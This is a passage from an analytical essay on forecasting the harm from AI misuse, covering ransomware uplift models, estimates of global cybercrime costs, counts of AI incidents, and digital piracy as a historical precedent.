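| Harm from AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |

Different ways of combining the classes gave a chance of extinction by 2070 from one in 10,000 to one in six. The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. The range for the share of humanity's resources that AGI would control was 5% to 60%.

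Choices within a single reference class matter almost as much. About half of the species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them. Freitas-Groff also divided that figure by the eight species of great ape, since he knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven, and got about 6%. Dividing by 450 primate species gave 0.1%. These figures differ only because the definition of an intelligent species changed.

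The figure for inventions has a similar weakness. No invention has wiped out humanity, so the observed frequency is zero. Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical assumption that gives an estimate of 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1) for *n* inventions without an extinction. A list of seven inventions gives about 6% and a list of 80 gives 0.6%, so a longer list lowers the estimate even if nothing else has changed.

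He calls the work a rough, non-academic exercise. Forecasts of ordinary misuse should vary less than forecasts of human extinction, because fraud and password theft happen every day and their outcomes are at least partly observable.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on such estimates. They have also argued that organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. These positions are compatible because there is much more evidence about how quickly people adopt new tools than about extinction.

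Freitas-Groff responds to the charge that his approach is "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps answering with a class that suits it. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his collection, the case for serious worry depends heavily on what humans did to other animals.

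### Forecasting without past cases

Someone who rejects every reference class has only the inside view to forecast with. In Kahneman and Tversky's formula, this amounts to setting ρ at 1, as if earlier predictions of this kind had been perfect, which they were not. In their 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues covered technologies they thought plausible within five years, and they expected AI to ease the trade-off between mass attacks and tailored ones. Seven years later, Carlini and colleagues wrote that attackers could still almost never achieve both. The 2018 report may have been right about the direction, but the change took longer than a reader would have expected.

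Forecasts that avoid historical analogies often still rely on past cases without stating them. The essayist who argued against analogies described his own expectations as a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends". A commenter replied that such intuitions are "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". Like drawing an analogy, extending a trend assumes that the future will resemble some part of the past, and the forecaster has to choose which part.

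This reply does not fix a poorly chosen reference class. If AI has changed how attacks scale, averaging a sound argument with an obsolete frequency makes the forecast worse, and nothing in the formula shows that this has happened. But the claim that AI breaks the pattern can also become impossible to refute if its supporters answer every precedent by imagining a more capable future model. They can avoid this by naming the feature that differs and the outcome it should change. For example, a forecaster can check the claim that tailored attacks will get past filters that stop uniform ones, but not the bare claim that AI is different.

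People who argue that AI breaks the pattern still rely on parts of the historical record. Schneier begins with script kiddies, and Carlini and colleagues begin with the economics of ransomware. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies, which put the timeline at months, told leaders to cut unnecessary connections, install security updates faster and deal with obsolete systems. They acknowledged that these actions "are not new".

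## The case for combining a measured baseline with an estimate of AI's effect

Forecasters can use the record of past crime while accounting for how AI changes crime. They take the current level of harm from the record, estimate separately how much AI will change it, and combine the two. If telephone fraud costs a country £1 billion a year and AI increases that by 30%, the forecast is £1.3 billion. The £1 billion is the baseline, or the harm that would occur without AI, and the 30% is the uplift, or the increase in harm or in offenders' success that comes from using AI.

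People who take this middle position usually split the harm into factors, because AI may affect some more than others:

expected harm per year = number of offenders × attacks per offender × chance that an attack succeeds × harm per successful attack

A chatbot that explains hacking might bring in new offenders, while an agent that works unattended lets each offender attack more often. More convincing messages raise the chance of success, and a model that searches stolen emails for secrets raises the harm from each success. These four factors multiply, so if AI increased each by 20%, total harm would slightly more than double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). Errors multiply too, so an analyst who guesses each factor at twice its true value will overstate the harm sixteenfold.

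### Building the model, with ransomware as the example

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to nine kinds of cyberattack, using a six-step method. Many of them work at SaferAI, which specialises in AI risk management.

They began by choosing scenarios, each a combination of attacker, target and method, ranging from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments by email to a state that steals secrets. They kept scenarios that were realistic, common in the past and different from one another, and in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Because they selected for an expected AI effect, it is unsurprising that most of the scenarios later showed some uplift.

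Next they divided each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 objectives, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. The attacker must complete every stage in the scenario, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances of completing each stage, given success at the one before.

Murray and colleagues' fully worked scenario is a ransomware gang of about ten people that attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. The gang copies a victim's files, encrypts the originals and demands money both to unlock them and to keep the copies private. They put the chance of moving from the first infected machine to the rest of the network at 65%, of collecting the files at 90%, of keeping control of the infected machines at 90% and of encrypting the data at 80%. Those four multiply to about 42%. The other stages, which include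 breaking in and gaining administrator access, bring the overall chance of success down to 6.4%.

Splitting the attack into stages shows where AI could matter. If AI made the file-collection stage certain to succeed, the overall success rate would rise only from 6.4% to about 7.1%. Doubling the chance of success at a stage where most attacks fail would double the overall rate.

The third step was to estimate the baseline, using police figures, security companies' reports and individual cases.

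| Factor, without AI | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs carrying out this kind of attack | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% | No overall range given |
| Ransom per successful attack, averaged over victims who pay and victims who don't | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Victim's recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

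Multiplying these gives 128 successful attacks and about $102 million of harm a year. Victims spend roughly four times as much on recovery as they pay in ransom, so offenders' income is a poor measure of the damage they do.

The baseline of ten gangs depends heavily on judgement. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 groups that rent ransomware from its developers and assumed that 200 of them were ten-person gangs. They assumed that 40% of those gangs attacked companies of the right size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those broke in through software flaws. Lower assumptions at each stage gave one gang, and higher ones gave 40. They checked the result by calculating that each gang member would earn about $210,000 a year before costs, which seemed plausible.

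The fourth step was to choose evidence of what AI can do, and the researchers used two tests of hacking ability. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from schemes that pay people to report them. They tied each factor to whichever test seemed more relevant. The chance of breaking in, for example, depends on BountyBench. They acknowledged that neither test gives much evidence of how well AI can negotiate a ransom.

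The fifth step was to estimate uplift. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each of a series of increasingly difficult test tasks, the experts estimated what each factor in the ransomware scenario would be if attackers had an AI that could do that task. Each expert made about 50 sets of estimates, giving a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and revised them, a procedure known as the Delphi method.

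This took so much effort that the human experts covered only one scenario. For the other eight, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary specialists, including a malware engineer and an intelligence analyst. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

In the last step, a computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values. It repeated this many thousands of times, which produced a spread of possible totals.

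### What the model found

In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated harm was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than with no AI, and higher still with a hypothetical AI that could do every task the team drew from the two tests. Amateur email fraud had the largest increase from the AI of 2025, because the simulated experts thought that models could already research victims and write them personalized messages.

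No single factor drove the increases across all nine scenarios, and the number of attacks per offender was never the most important one. The simulated experts explained that attackers would still lack infrastructure and would risk attracting the police. Booter staff told Collier and colleagues similar things about the work of keeping an illegal service running.

Estimated harm fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. The fall may also be a side effect of the method, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. Narrowing a range skewed toward high values lowers its average even if the best guess stays the same. These two results are therefore weak evidence that AI would reduce harm.

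For ransomware against smaller companies, the simulated experts raised the most likely number of gangs from 10 to 12 with the AI of 2025, and to 18 with the hypothetical AI. They raised attacks per gang from 200 to 215 and then to about 250. The most likely total was $103 million a year with the AI of 2025 and $196 million with the hypothetical AI. But the middle 90% of the simulated totals ran from $9 million to $1.7 billion with the former and from $30 million to $2.9 billion with the latter. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

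The human experts expected much larger increases in the same scenario, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups' estimates of the chances of success at each stage were usually within 6% of each other. But the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower for how many gangs there would be, how often they would attack and how much damage they would do. So the groups disagreed less about whether AI helps with the hacking than about how many people take up a crime and how far they expand it. Earlier illicit markets provide some evidence on the last two questions, whereas tests of AI models provide almost none.

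The AI of October 2025 is also out of date. The best model at the time solved about 55% of the Cybench puzzles, and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos half a year later. The figures for the hypothetical AI may now be the better guide.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that each factor can rise without affecting the others. Competition between booters is one reason to doubt this. Similarly, if AI doubled the number of ransomware gangs, they might spend more of their time attacking companies that another gang had already hit, and average takings would fall.

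Defenders also respond, but Murray and colleagues left defenders' use of AI out of their model, arguing that attackers are likely to adopt it faster. That may be right for a small manufacturer, but it is less convincing for a large email provider with a shared filter.

A crime with no history has a baseline of zero, and multiplying that by any uplift still gives zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. Such attacks have no past rate, so the forecaster has to estimate the number directly, using the inside view. People who fear that AI will give dangerous abilities to millions of newcomers are worried about this kind of case.

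For rare crimes, forecasters can at least use the few examples that exist. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published in July 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, looks at worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017 and destroyed data. It uses past cases and a small survey of security experts and skilled forecasters to estimate attackers' ability and willingness, and the resulting damage. It concludes that the main obstacle to such a worm is finding a flaw that lets it spread through widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. A forecaster can then concentrate on how quickly AI removes that obstacle.

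The formula also needs evidence that criminals will use an AI capability once it exists. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that researchers too often treat a high test score as a risk. To judge adoption, they suggest also asking whether the AI cuts costs, lets offenders work on a larger scale, needs little expertise and helps them get past defences.

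AI-written phishing emails seem to do well on all four, yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found little sign of a surge. The FBI recorded no notable rise in phishing complaints in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group that counts phishing attacks recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a company that gave away free web addresses. Losing that supply of addresses apparently affected the number of attacks more than any improvement in the writing did. But this evidence covers only the first year or so, when slow adoption would be hard to distinguish from none.

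The teams making these arguments overlap, as with the Cambridge research on cybercrime. Swanda also worked on the nine-scenario model, and Lukošiūtė led GovAI's research on the size of the baseline.

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the question of whether people will misuse an AI system into three stages, which helps to keep the kinds of evidence apart. The stages are plausibility (whether the system can do the harmful task at all), performance (how well it does the task compared with the alternatives) and observed use (whether anyone is using it for the task). In a 2023 exercise the paper describes, students got a chatbot to suggest four viruses that could cause a pandemic. This showed plausibility, but nobody had compared the chatbot with an ordinary web search, so the exercise gave little evidence about uplift. In the ransomware model, the tests of hacking skill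 belong to the first two stages, while the numbers of gangs and attacks depend on the third.

### Whether anyone knows the baseline

A percentage increase is useful only if the baseline is known. Published estimates of the yearly cost of cybercrime range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a review for GovAI, covers 27 estimates based on six kinds of evidence. Seven were stated directly, and the team calculated the other 20 from narrower data.

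| Kind of evidence | Estimates | How it leads to a total | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of victims | 11 | Ask a sample of people or firms about their losses and scale up | Nobody checks the answers |
| Reports to the authorities | 5 | Scale up reported losses to allow for unreported ones | The share that victims report is uncertain |
| Economic models | 4 | Extend the cost of known incidents to the whole economy | Known incidents are unusually severe |
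| No published method | 4 | Unknown | Outsiders cannot check it |
| Cryptocurrency payments | 2 | Add up payments to criminals' known accounts | Misses money paid in other ways |
| Scammers' takings | 1 | Scale up earnings described by people trafficked into scam centres | Covers only one kind of crime |

The FBI's figures show how sensitive these totals are. Americans and others reported $16.6 billion of losses to its complaint centre in 2024. Lukosiute and colleagues assumed that victims report only one crime in ten, a share that the centre's head had suggested in 2016. They then multiplied by 3.8, because the world economy is 3.8 times the size of the American one:

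$16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8 = $630.8 billion

If victims reported 90% of crimes instead of 10%, the total would be about $70 billion, one-ninth as much. Multiplying reported losses by ten also assumes that unreported losses are as large as reported ones, which is doubtful because someone who loses $50,000 has more reason to report it than someone who loses $50.

Lukosiute and colleagues combined three sources for their own estimate. An American academic survey, scaled to the world, gave about $200 billion a year in money stolen from individuals. A British government survey gave another $200 billion in losses and repair costs for businesses. They added about $100 billion for spending on protection, for a total of roughly $500 billion. Their 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, although the report's outline gives a narrower range of $200 billion to $550 billion.

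The total leaves out stolen trade secrets, lost business, damaged reputations and deaths. These omissions may be growing. Doyle and Moschetta (2026), in *Tracking the unseen*, write that cybercriminals used to avoid crimes that directly hurt people but now commonly disrupt essential services, for example by shutting down a hospital. A baseline in dollars can miss much of that harm.

### How a few answers can distort a survey

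About $400 billion of the $500 billion comes from surveys, which have a particular weakness. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, found that one or two answers often accounted for most of a survey's estimated loss. In a set of slides on the same work, Florêncio and Herley give the calculation behind these totals:

estimated total loss = (population ÷ number of people surveyed) × sum of the losses they report

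SiliconANGLE's *Good News on Security* (2012) quotes the example of a survey of 5,000 people in a population of 200 million. Each dollar of loss that a respondent reports adds $40,000 to the national estimate, so one person who wrongly reports a $50,000 loss adds $2 billion.

In many surveys such mistakes roughly cancel out, because some people guess too high and others too low. Here errors tend to push the total up, because somebody who lost nothing can exaggerate by any amount but cannot report a loss below zero.

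Discarding the largest answers doesn't solve the problem, because real losses are also concentrated in a few victims. If one firm in 1,000 suffers nearly all the damage, a survey of 2,000 firms will include two such firms on average, but it has about a one-in-seven chance of including none. The estimate could therefore be close to zero or far too high, even if the sample is fair and every firm answers truthfully.

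Lukosiute and colleagues prefer large, representative surveys because they include victims who never go to the police. That is a good reason to use surveys instead of complaint data, but surveys still have the errors that Florêncio and Herley describe. The width of GovAI's interval matters more than its central estimate.

### Testing a forecast in the trillions

A much larger and more widely circulated figure comes from Cybersecurity Ventures, which, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, projected that cybercrime would cost $10.5 trillion a year by 2025, growing by about 15% a year from 2020. Costs double in five years at that rate, so the 2020 figure must have been about $5.2 trillion. About half of the projected cost therefore comes from assumed growth, and the rest depends on the source of the 2020 figure.

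The forum post *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year* describes a failed search for the calculation behind such claims. It notes that the world economy produces about $100 trillion a year and the software industry about $1 trillion, so the projected cost of cybercrime would equal a tenth of the world's output and ten times the software industry's. The security company eSentire published a similar figure of $9.5 trillion for 2024, which Lukosiute and colleagues list among the estimates with no published method.

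The forecast is also hard to reconcile with spending on protection, which GovAI estimates at about $100 billion, or roughly 1% of the forecast losses. Companies do underinvest in security, but such a large gap would be surprising if losses were that high.

The projection is higher partly because it includes lost productivity, stolen intellectual property and other costs that GovAI leaves out. Economic models published by the RAND Corporation in 2018, which also include indirect costs, produced totals from hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of dollars, so a cost in the trillions is possible on a broad definition. But without a published calculation, the $10.5 trillion figure can't serve as a baseline. Applying a 20% uplift to it would appear to add $2.1 trillion, about four times GovAI's estimate of all present damage.

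### Why a 20% rise could go unnoticed

Some AI companies have safety policies that call for stronger safeguards if their models could cause around $100 billion of damage. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that, with a baseline of $500 billion in cybercrime damage, AI would reach that threshold by increasing the damage by 20%. It could do so by making existing scams somewhat more efficient, without enabling new kinds of attack. A 2% increase would add $10 billion, and a 0.2% increase would add $1 billion.

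Uncertainty in the baseline makes the forecast uncertain too. Adding $100 billion in harm would require cybercrime to double if the baseline is $100 billion, but to rise by only 10% if it is $1 trillion. A 20% increase from $500 billion gives $600 billion, which is well inside the interval for existing harm.

A survey with a constant error would still show a rise, but the errors in crime data change from year to year. If victims reported 12% of their losses instead of 10%, the FBI's total would rise by 20% with no change in crime. Losses may also have been growing before AI, so an analyst would need to know how fast they would have grown without it.

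Counting spending on protection as damage also means that measured damage can rise while thefts fall. If companies respond to AI by spending $50 billion more on security and thefts fall by $30 billion, measured damage rises by $20 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues note that AI could reduce cybercrime overall if it helps defenders more than attackers.

A company therefore cannot wait for loss figures to show that its models have passed a $100 billion threshold. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest more direct signs of AI's effect, such as AI-written code in malware samples, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in how many people fraud operations employ. These signs could show which factor in the formula was changing, though they would not measure the damage.

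### Counting AI incidents instead

Another way to avoid the baseline problem is to count the cases in which AI caused harm. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of such cases and near misses, compiled largely from news reports, that groups reports of the same event. A team at an AI forecasting hackathon used it to predict that annual recorded incidents would grow 6- to 11-fold by 2030, or about 43% to 62% a year over five years, with deliberate misuse among the fastest-growing categories.

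The team fitted a curve to the yearly totals, assuming that each year's expected count is a constant multiple of the previous year's. They allowed the growth rate to change around 2021, when the number of recorded incidents began to climb, and gave recent years more weight. They tested the method by forecasting 2022 to 2024 using only earlier data. It did much better than a simple average of recent years in 2024, when incidents surged, but it did not beat that average every time.

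The model has no saturation point, so it projects growth for as long as the forecast runs. Most of the caution about AI misuse in research on booters and other cybercrime is about when growth stops, which this method cannot predict.

The count also depends on journalists and on the people who enter the cases, and one person compiled half of the reports. If harm doubled and the share of cases that reached the database tripled, the count would rise sixfold. The count can also understate growth, because a newspaper may report the first voice-cloning scam in its town and ignore the fiftieth. Each incident is counted once, so a crude fake that fooled nobody counts as much as a theft of millions. The forecast is reasonable evidence that public reports of AI harm will multiply, but weak evidence of how much money will be lost or how many people will be hurt.

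Goldstein and Sastry warn that adding more cases may not help. Undetected misuse probably differs from misuse that makes the news, so a larger collection of public cases can give a less accurate picture of misuse overall. For example, the database may never include a fraudster whose cloned voice fools a bank, but may soon include one whose clone is obviously fake.

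## Does near-free copying make harm grow without limit? Evidence from piracy

The projection of AI incidents to 2030 extended a growth curve with no saturation point. That seems reasonable when one more copy costs almost nothing, and people who forecast the effects of digital piracy once reasoned the same way. In 2010 consultants projected that piracy would cause the European Union to lose up to €240 billion in sales and 1.2 million jobs by 2015. Napster made music copying easy more than 25 years ago, so enough time has passed to compare such forecasts with what happened.

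By the autumn of 2002 the record companies' lawsuits had closed Napster, and its users had moved to other networks. According to *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales* (Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf, 2007), about 10 million people were on the main networks at any moment in 2006, and CD shipments in the United States fell by 25% between 2000 and 2005. Record companies sued thousands of people for sharing files. Meanwhile, Apple began selling single songs for 99 cents, and subscription services such as Spotify later offered most recorded music for a monthly fee.

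### How many copies replace a sale

An illegal copy costs a record company money only if the person would otherwise have paid. Economists call the share of illegal copies that replace a sale the substitution rate, and use it to estimate losses:

lost revenue = illegal copies × substitution rate × price

*Building a Digital Economy* (TERA Consultants, 2010) estimates how much revenue illegal downloads took from recorded music in France in 2008. It starts from 778 million illegally downloaded songs and assumes that 10% of them replaced a purchase. It values each lost sale at an average of €2.34, assuming that nine out of ten would have been a €1 song and the tenth a €14.40 CD. Multiplying these gives a loss of about €182 million, or 17% of the €1.06 billion that the French spent on recorded music that year.

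If every download had replaced a sale, the loss would have been €1.8 billion. That would mean that without piracy the French would have bought nearly three times as much music as they did, which is hard to believe. If 2% of downloads had replaced a sale, the loss would have been €36 million. The number of copies is the same in both cases, so it is a poor measure of the damage.

The rate should also fall as copying grows, because copying can't displace more purchases than people would have made. Rob and Waldfogel (2004), in *Piracy on the High C's*, asked 92 American students how much they valued 1,209 albums that they had bought or downloaded. If the students would have bought any album worth more than $15 to them, downloading cut their average spending on recent hits from $126 to $101. The record companies could not lose more than $126 per student on those hits, however many albums the students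 downloaded.

The students gained more than the companies lost. Downloading was worth about $70 to each student, made up of $25 they saved and $45 of enjoyment from music they would never have paid for.

### Why the studies disagree

Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf had records of 1.75 million downloads from two file-sharing servers over 17 weeks in late 2002, and matched the American downloads to weekly sales of 680 albums. Simply comparing downloads with sales would be misleading, because a popular album sells well and attracts downloaders in the same week. They therefore used school holidays in other countries, which affected how quickly files transferred and so changed the number of downloads without changing Americans' taste in music.

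Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2007) found that file sharing had an effect on album sales that they could not distinguish from zero. Even their least precise estimates ruled out a loss of more than 24.1 million albums a year, or 3% of sales. They also found that American households without a computer, which were unlikely to be sharing files, had cut their spending on CDs by 43% since 1999.

Rob and Waldfogel surveyed 412 students about their purchases and downloads, and used differences in broadband access to separate the effect of downloading from the students' tastes. They estimated that every five albums downloaded replaced about one purchase, possibly more, and that this reduced the group's purchases in 2003 by about 10%. Students at a few universities are not typical music buyers, so the result cannot be scaled up to the whole country.

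Liebowitz (2008) compared American cities with different levels of internet access between 1998 and 2003. He estimated that without file sharing people would have bought 3.55 albums each in 2003, but they bought 2.28, a loss of 36%. Internet access could also have reduced music sales by giving people other things to do, so he measured its effect on television and radio use and found a drop of only 7% to 13%.

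The three designs measure different things. Weekly data can show whether a download replaces a purchase at about the same time, but people keep their files, and someone with thousands of songs may stop buying music altogether. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf allowed for some delay, but 17 weeks of data is too little to detect such a change. The city comparison can detect it, but its estimate may include other effects of the internet. For a forecast over several years, that error seems less serious than missing the change, so I would put more weight on the larger estimates.

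Most of the literature also finds that piracy harms sales. Hughes and Smith (2024), in *Do Copyright Professors Pay Attention To Economists?*, counted 34 peer-reviewed studies of whether online piracy harms legal sales, and 29 found that it does. Smith co-wrote some of those studies, so the count is not a fully independent check. Liebowitz (2016), in *How much of the decline in sound recording sales*, converted the published results to a common measure and concluded that most of them imply that file sharing could explain the whole fall in record sales up to about 2005. He has also criticised the 2007 study in *Why the Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf Article on File Sharing Is Not Credible*, partly because its download data have never been public. In 2016 Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf still held that piracy had contributed to the decline but was not its main cause.

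Law journals give a different impression. Hughes and Smith found that these journals had cited the five studies showing no harm 120 times and the 29 showing harm 99 times. The 2007 study received 110 of the 120 citations. A forecaster who learned about piracy from law journals could easily choose the right past case and still get its outcome wrong.

### The forecast of €240 billion

TERA Consultants produced their forecast for the International Chamber of Commerce, which was campaigning against piracy. They estimated that piracy of music, films, television series and software had cost European sellers €9.9 billion in 2008. They attributed €4.5 billion of this to software by assuming that half of all pirated programs replaced a sale.

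They then assumed that losses would grow as fast as internet traffic. In the lower scenario, all losses followed file-sharing traffic, which Cisco, a maker of network equipment, expected to grow by 18% a year. Losses reached €32 billion in 2015. In the higher scenario, software losses still grew by 18% a year, but the rest followed all consumer internet traffic, at 34%. Over seven years that gives:

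€5.34 billion × 1.34⁷ + €4.54 billion × 1.18⁷ = €41.4 billion + €14.5 billion ≈ €56 billion

The headline figure of €240 billion is the total loss over the eight years from 2008 to 2015. To estimate job losses, the consultants divided lost sales by sales per worker (€70,000 in music, for example) and doubled the result to include suppliers. They also assumed that jobs lost in one year would not come back.

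Traffic is a poor measure of copying, since a film in higher resolution uses more data but is still one film. The method also assumes that the substitution rate stays the same as copying multiplies. By the consultants' figures, the French spent about €4 billion on music, films and television series in 2008, 15% of the European total, so Europeans spent about €27 billion. The forecast implies that without piracy they would have spent an extra €41 billion in 2015, one and a half times what they spent in 2008.

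The consultants said they were assuming no significant change in policy. Policy did change, so their forecast is hard to refute. In 2012 American authorities closed Megaupload, a file-hosting site the consultants had used as an example. But a forecast that assumes nobody will react is of limited use when the losses give companies and governments a reason to react.

In the Social Science Research Council's *Piracy and Jobs in Europe*, Joe Karaganis made two other objections to the job figures. First, people who save money on DVDs spend it on food, housing or other entertainment, which also supports jobs. Second, Europe imports much of what it pirates. Hollywood studios had about 80% of the EU film market, so a good part of the loss fell on American companies. The consultants admitted in their last appendix that they had not separated local products from foreign ones because they lacked the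 data.

These objections weaken the claim about Europe's economy more than the claim about record companies, which still lose money even if grocers gain. They also don't apply well to fraud, because a scammer's spending of stolen money doesn't reduce the victim's loss.

In 2014 TERA Consultants claimed that piracy had caused the loss of between 64,089 and 955,125 jobs from 2008 to 2011. The firm compared employment in the creative industries with what it would have been had it grown as fast as the whole economy or the service sector, and attributed the shortfall to piracy. The choice of benchmark changed the estimate about fifteenfold, which is another example of the reference class problem.

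Karaganis replied on Infojustice that the most heavily pirated industries had done comparatively well. Over those years, jobs in film and television rose from about 720,000 to 760,000, and jobs in computer programming and consultancy rose by 6.7%. Publishing, which had much less piracy, lost 9% of its jobs. Film and television might have grown faster without piracy, and the figures end four years before the forecast does. Still, they are not what one would expect if piracy were destroying jobs on the projected scale.

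### What happened to music and to pirate sites

Recorded music gives a longer test. Revenue fell for most of the 15 years after 1999. Liebowitz reports a 70% decline in the United States by 2013, and worldwide revenue was down to $14 billion in 2014, according to WIPO Magazine's *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry*. Worldwide revenue began to grow in 2015, the year in which the consultants expected the largest losses. It grew every year through 2025, when it reached $31.7 billion, according to the *Global Music Report 2026* from IFPI, the record companies' international association.

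Inflation accounts for part of that recovery. American consumer prices rose by about 36% between 2014 and 2025, so the $14 billion of 2014 is worth about $19 billion in 2025 money, and revenue grew by about two-thirds in real terms. Prices have nearly doubled since 1999, so the $31.7 billion of 2025 is worth roughly $16.4 billion in 1999 money. Record companies took more than $20 billion in 1999, so in real terms the industry is still about a fifth smaller than at its peak, or more. These comparisons are approximate because IFPI recalculates past totals each year at new exchange rates.

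So the damage had a limit, but near-free copying may still have cost the industry a large part of its income for over a decade. We also cannot tell from the recovery how much larger revenue would be today if piracy had never existed.

Visits to pirate sites are now also falling. MUSO's *2025 Piracy Trends and Insights* (2026) puts them at 216.3 billion in 2024 and 185.6 billion in 2025, a drop of 14.2%. MUSO sells protection against piracy, so it has little reason to understate the problem.

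| Pirated material | Visits in 2024 (billions) | Visits in 2025 (billions) | Change | MUSO's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 96.8 | 83.4 | −13.8% | Rival services split up the programmes, which keeps piracy high |
| Publishing, mostly manga | 66.4 | 65.8 | −0.9% | Official translations arrive late or not at all |
| Film | 24.3 | 16.8 | −30.9% | Films reach legal services sooner, and the 2023 Hollywood strikes reduced the supply |
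| Software | 14.9 | 11.2 | −24.5% | Software has moved to online subscriptions |
| Music | 14.0 | 8.4 | −40.3% | Legal streaming is cheap and convenient |

### Why copying declined

The table supports the view that legal substitutes reduce piracy. Piracy fell most for music, which has the most complete legal services, and hardly at all for manga, which readers often can't buy in their own language. Music now has 837 million paid subscription accounts. But the table compares only five categories over one year, and MUSO came up with its explanations after it had the results. Music piracy also partly recovered between 2021 and 2023, while revenue from legal music kept growing, so better legal services cannot be the whole explanation.

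People have also stopped collecting music files, even legal ones. Revenue from paid downloads and similar formats has fallen for 13 years in a row, according to IFPI. Some pirate sites therefore lost visitors for the same reason as legal download shops. This change in habits is hard to separate from the effect of legal substitutes, because streaming caused much of it.

The evidence on enforcement is less clear. Britain, which has long blocked pirate sites, fell from fourth to ninth place for television piracy, and MUSO thinks enforcement is a likely reason. Yet several large manga sites faced disruption or legal action in 2025, and visits to pirate sites for publishing barely changed. Readers seem to have found other sites. Enforcement may work better when people have a legal service to turn to, but these figures can't confirm that.

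Part of the decline may also come from how piracy is measured. MUSO counts visits, and one visit can mean a single episode or a download of thousands of songs. It doesn't count illegal television subscriptions, which sell hundreds of channels through an app or a box. A household that switches from free pirate websites to one of these subscriptions drops out of the count even if it watches just as much.

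The EU's Intellectual Property Office reports a similar decline in visits, from 10.2 per internet user a month in 2023 to 9.2 in 2024, but it uses MUSO's data. Bornas Cayuela (2026) acknowledges in *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union*, his slides for the office, that the office has no data on how much people watch through illegal subscriptions. It counts visits to the sites where people sign up and calculates results for sign-up rates of 5%, 10% and 15%. The highest result is three times the lowest, so the office can't tell whether these subscriptions have replaced much of the lost web traffic.

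Live sport, which people often watch this way, is an example. Visits for sport fell slightly, from about 9.9 billion to 9.7 billion, because television piracy visits fell overall, even though sport's share of them rose from 10.3% to 11.6%. MUSO calls sport the fastest-growing part of the category. Actual viewing could have risen or fallen.

### Which AI harms resemble piracy

As with piracy, making one more AI sexual image of a real person costs almost nothing, and many of the people who make these images are ordinary users with no criminal business. Piracy shows that an activity like this can spread to millions of people before any institution responds effectively, and that suing a few thousand of them may not stop the rest.

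Music piracy stopped growing because subscriptions supplied the same songs legally, but no company can legally offer a fake nude picture of a classmate made without her consent. Legal pornography might satisfy some people who would otherwise use the tools that make these pictures, but not someone who wants to humiliate a particular victim. The fall in music piracy therefore gives no reason to expect a similar fall in fake nudes.

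The limit on harm is also far higher for abusive images than for music piracy. A listener's copying can cost the industry no more than he would have spent on music, so his thousandth download adds almost nothing to the loss. Additional abusive images of the same person may also add less harm than the first, but an image of a new victim adds as much as ever, so harm can keep growing up to the number of people whose photographs are online.

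Comparing fraud to piracy has a similar problem. A student who would never spend more than $126 on hit albums can lose her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice. Except in cases such as fake investments, victims also aren't looking for something a legal firm could sell, so a better legal product would do little to protect them.

The AI misuse closest to piracy may be unauthorised imitation of songs and singers, because the user wants entertainment that a legal service could provide. IFPI reports that record companies are negotiating licences with AI developers. If these lead to good legal products, music streaming is a reasonable precedent.

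But streaming has created a new opportunity for theft. IFPI describes streaming fraud, in which people use fake plays of manipulated or fake recordings to collect royalties, as a growing threat. AI makes the recordings cheap to produce. The money comes out of what the services pay to musicians, so the yearly theft can't exceed total streaming revenue, which was just over $22 billion in 2025, but even a fraction of that would be serious.

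### What evidence would settle the question

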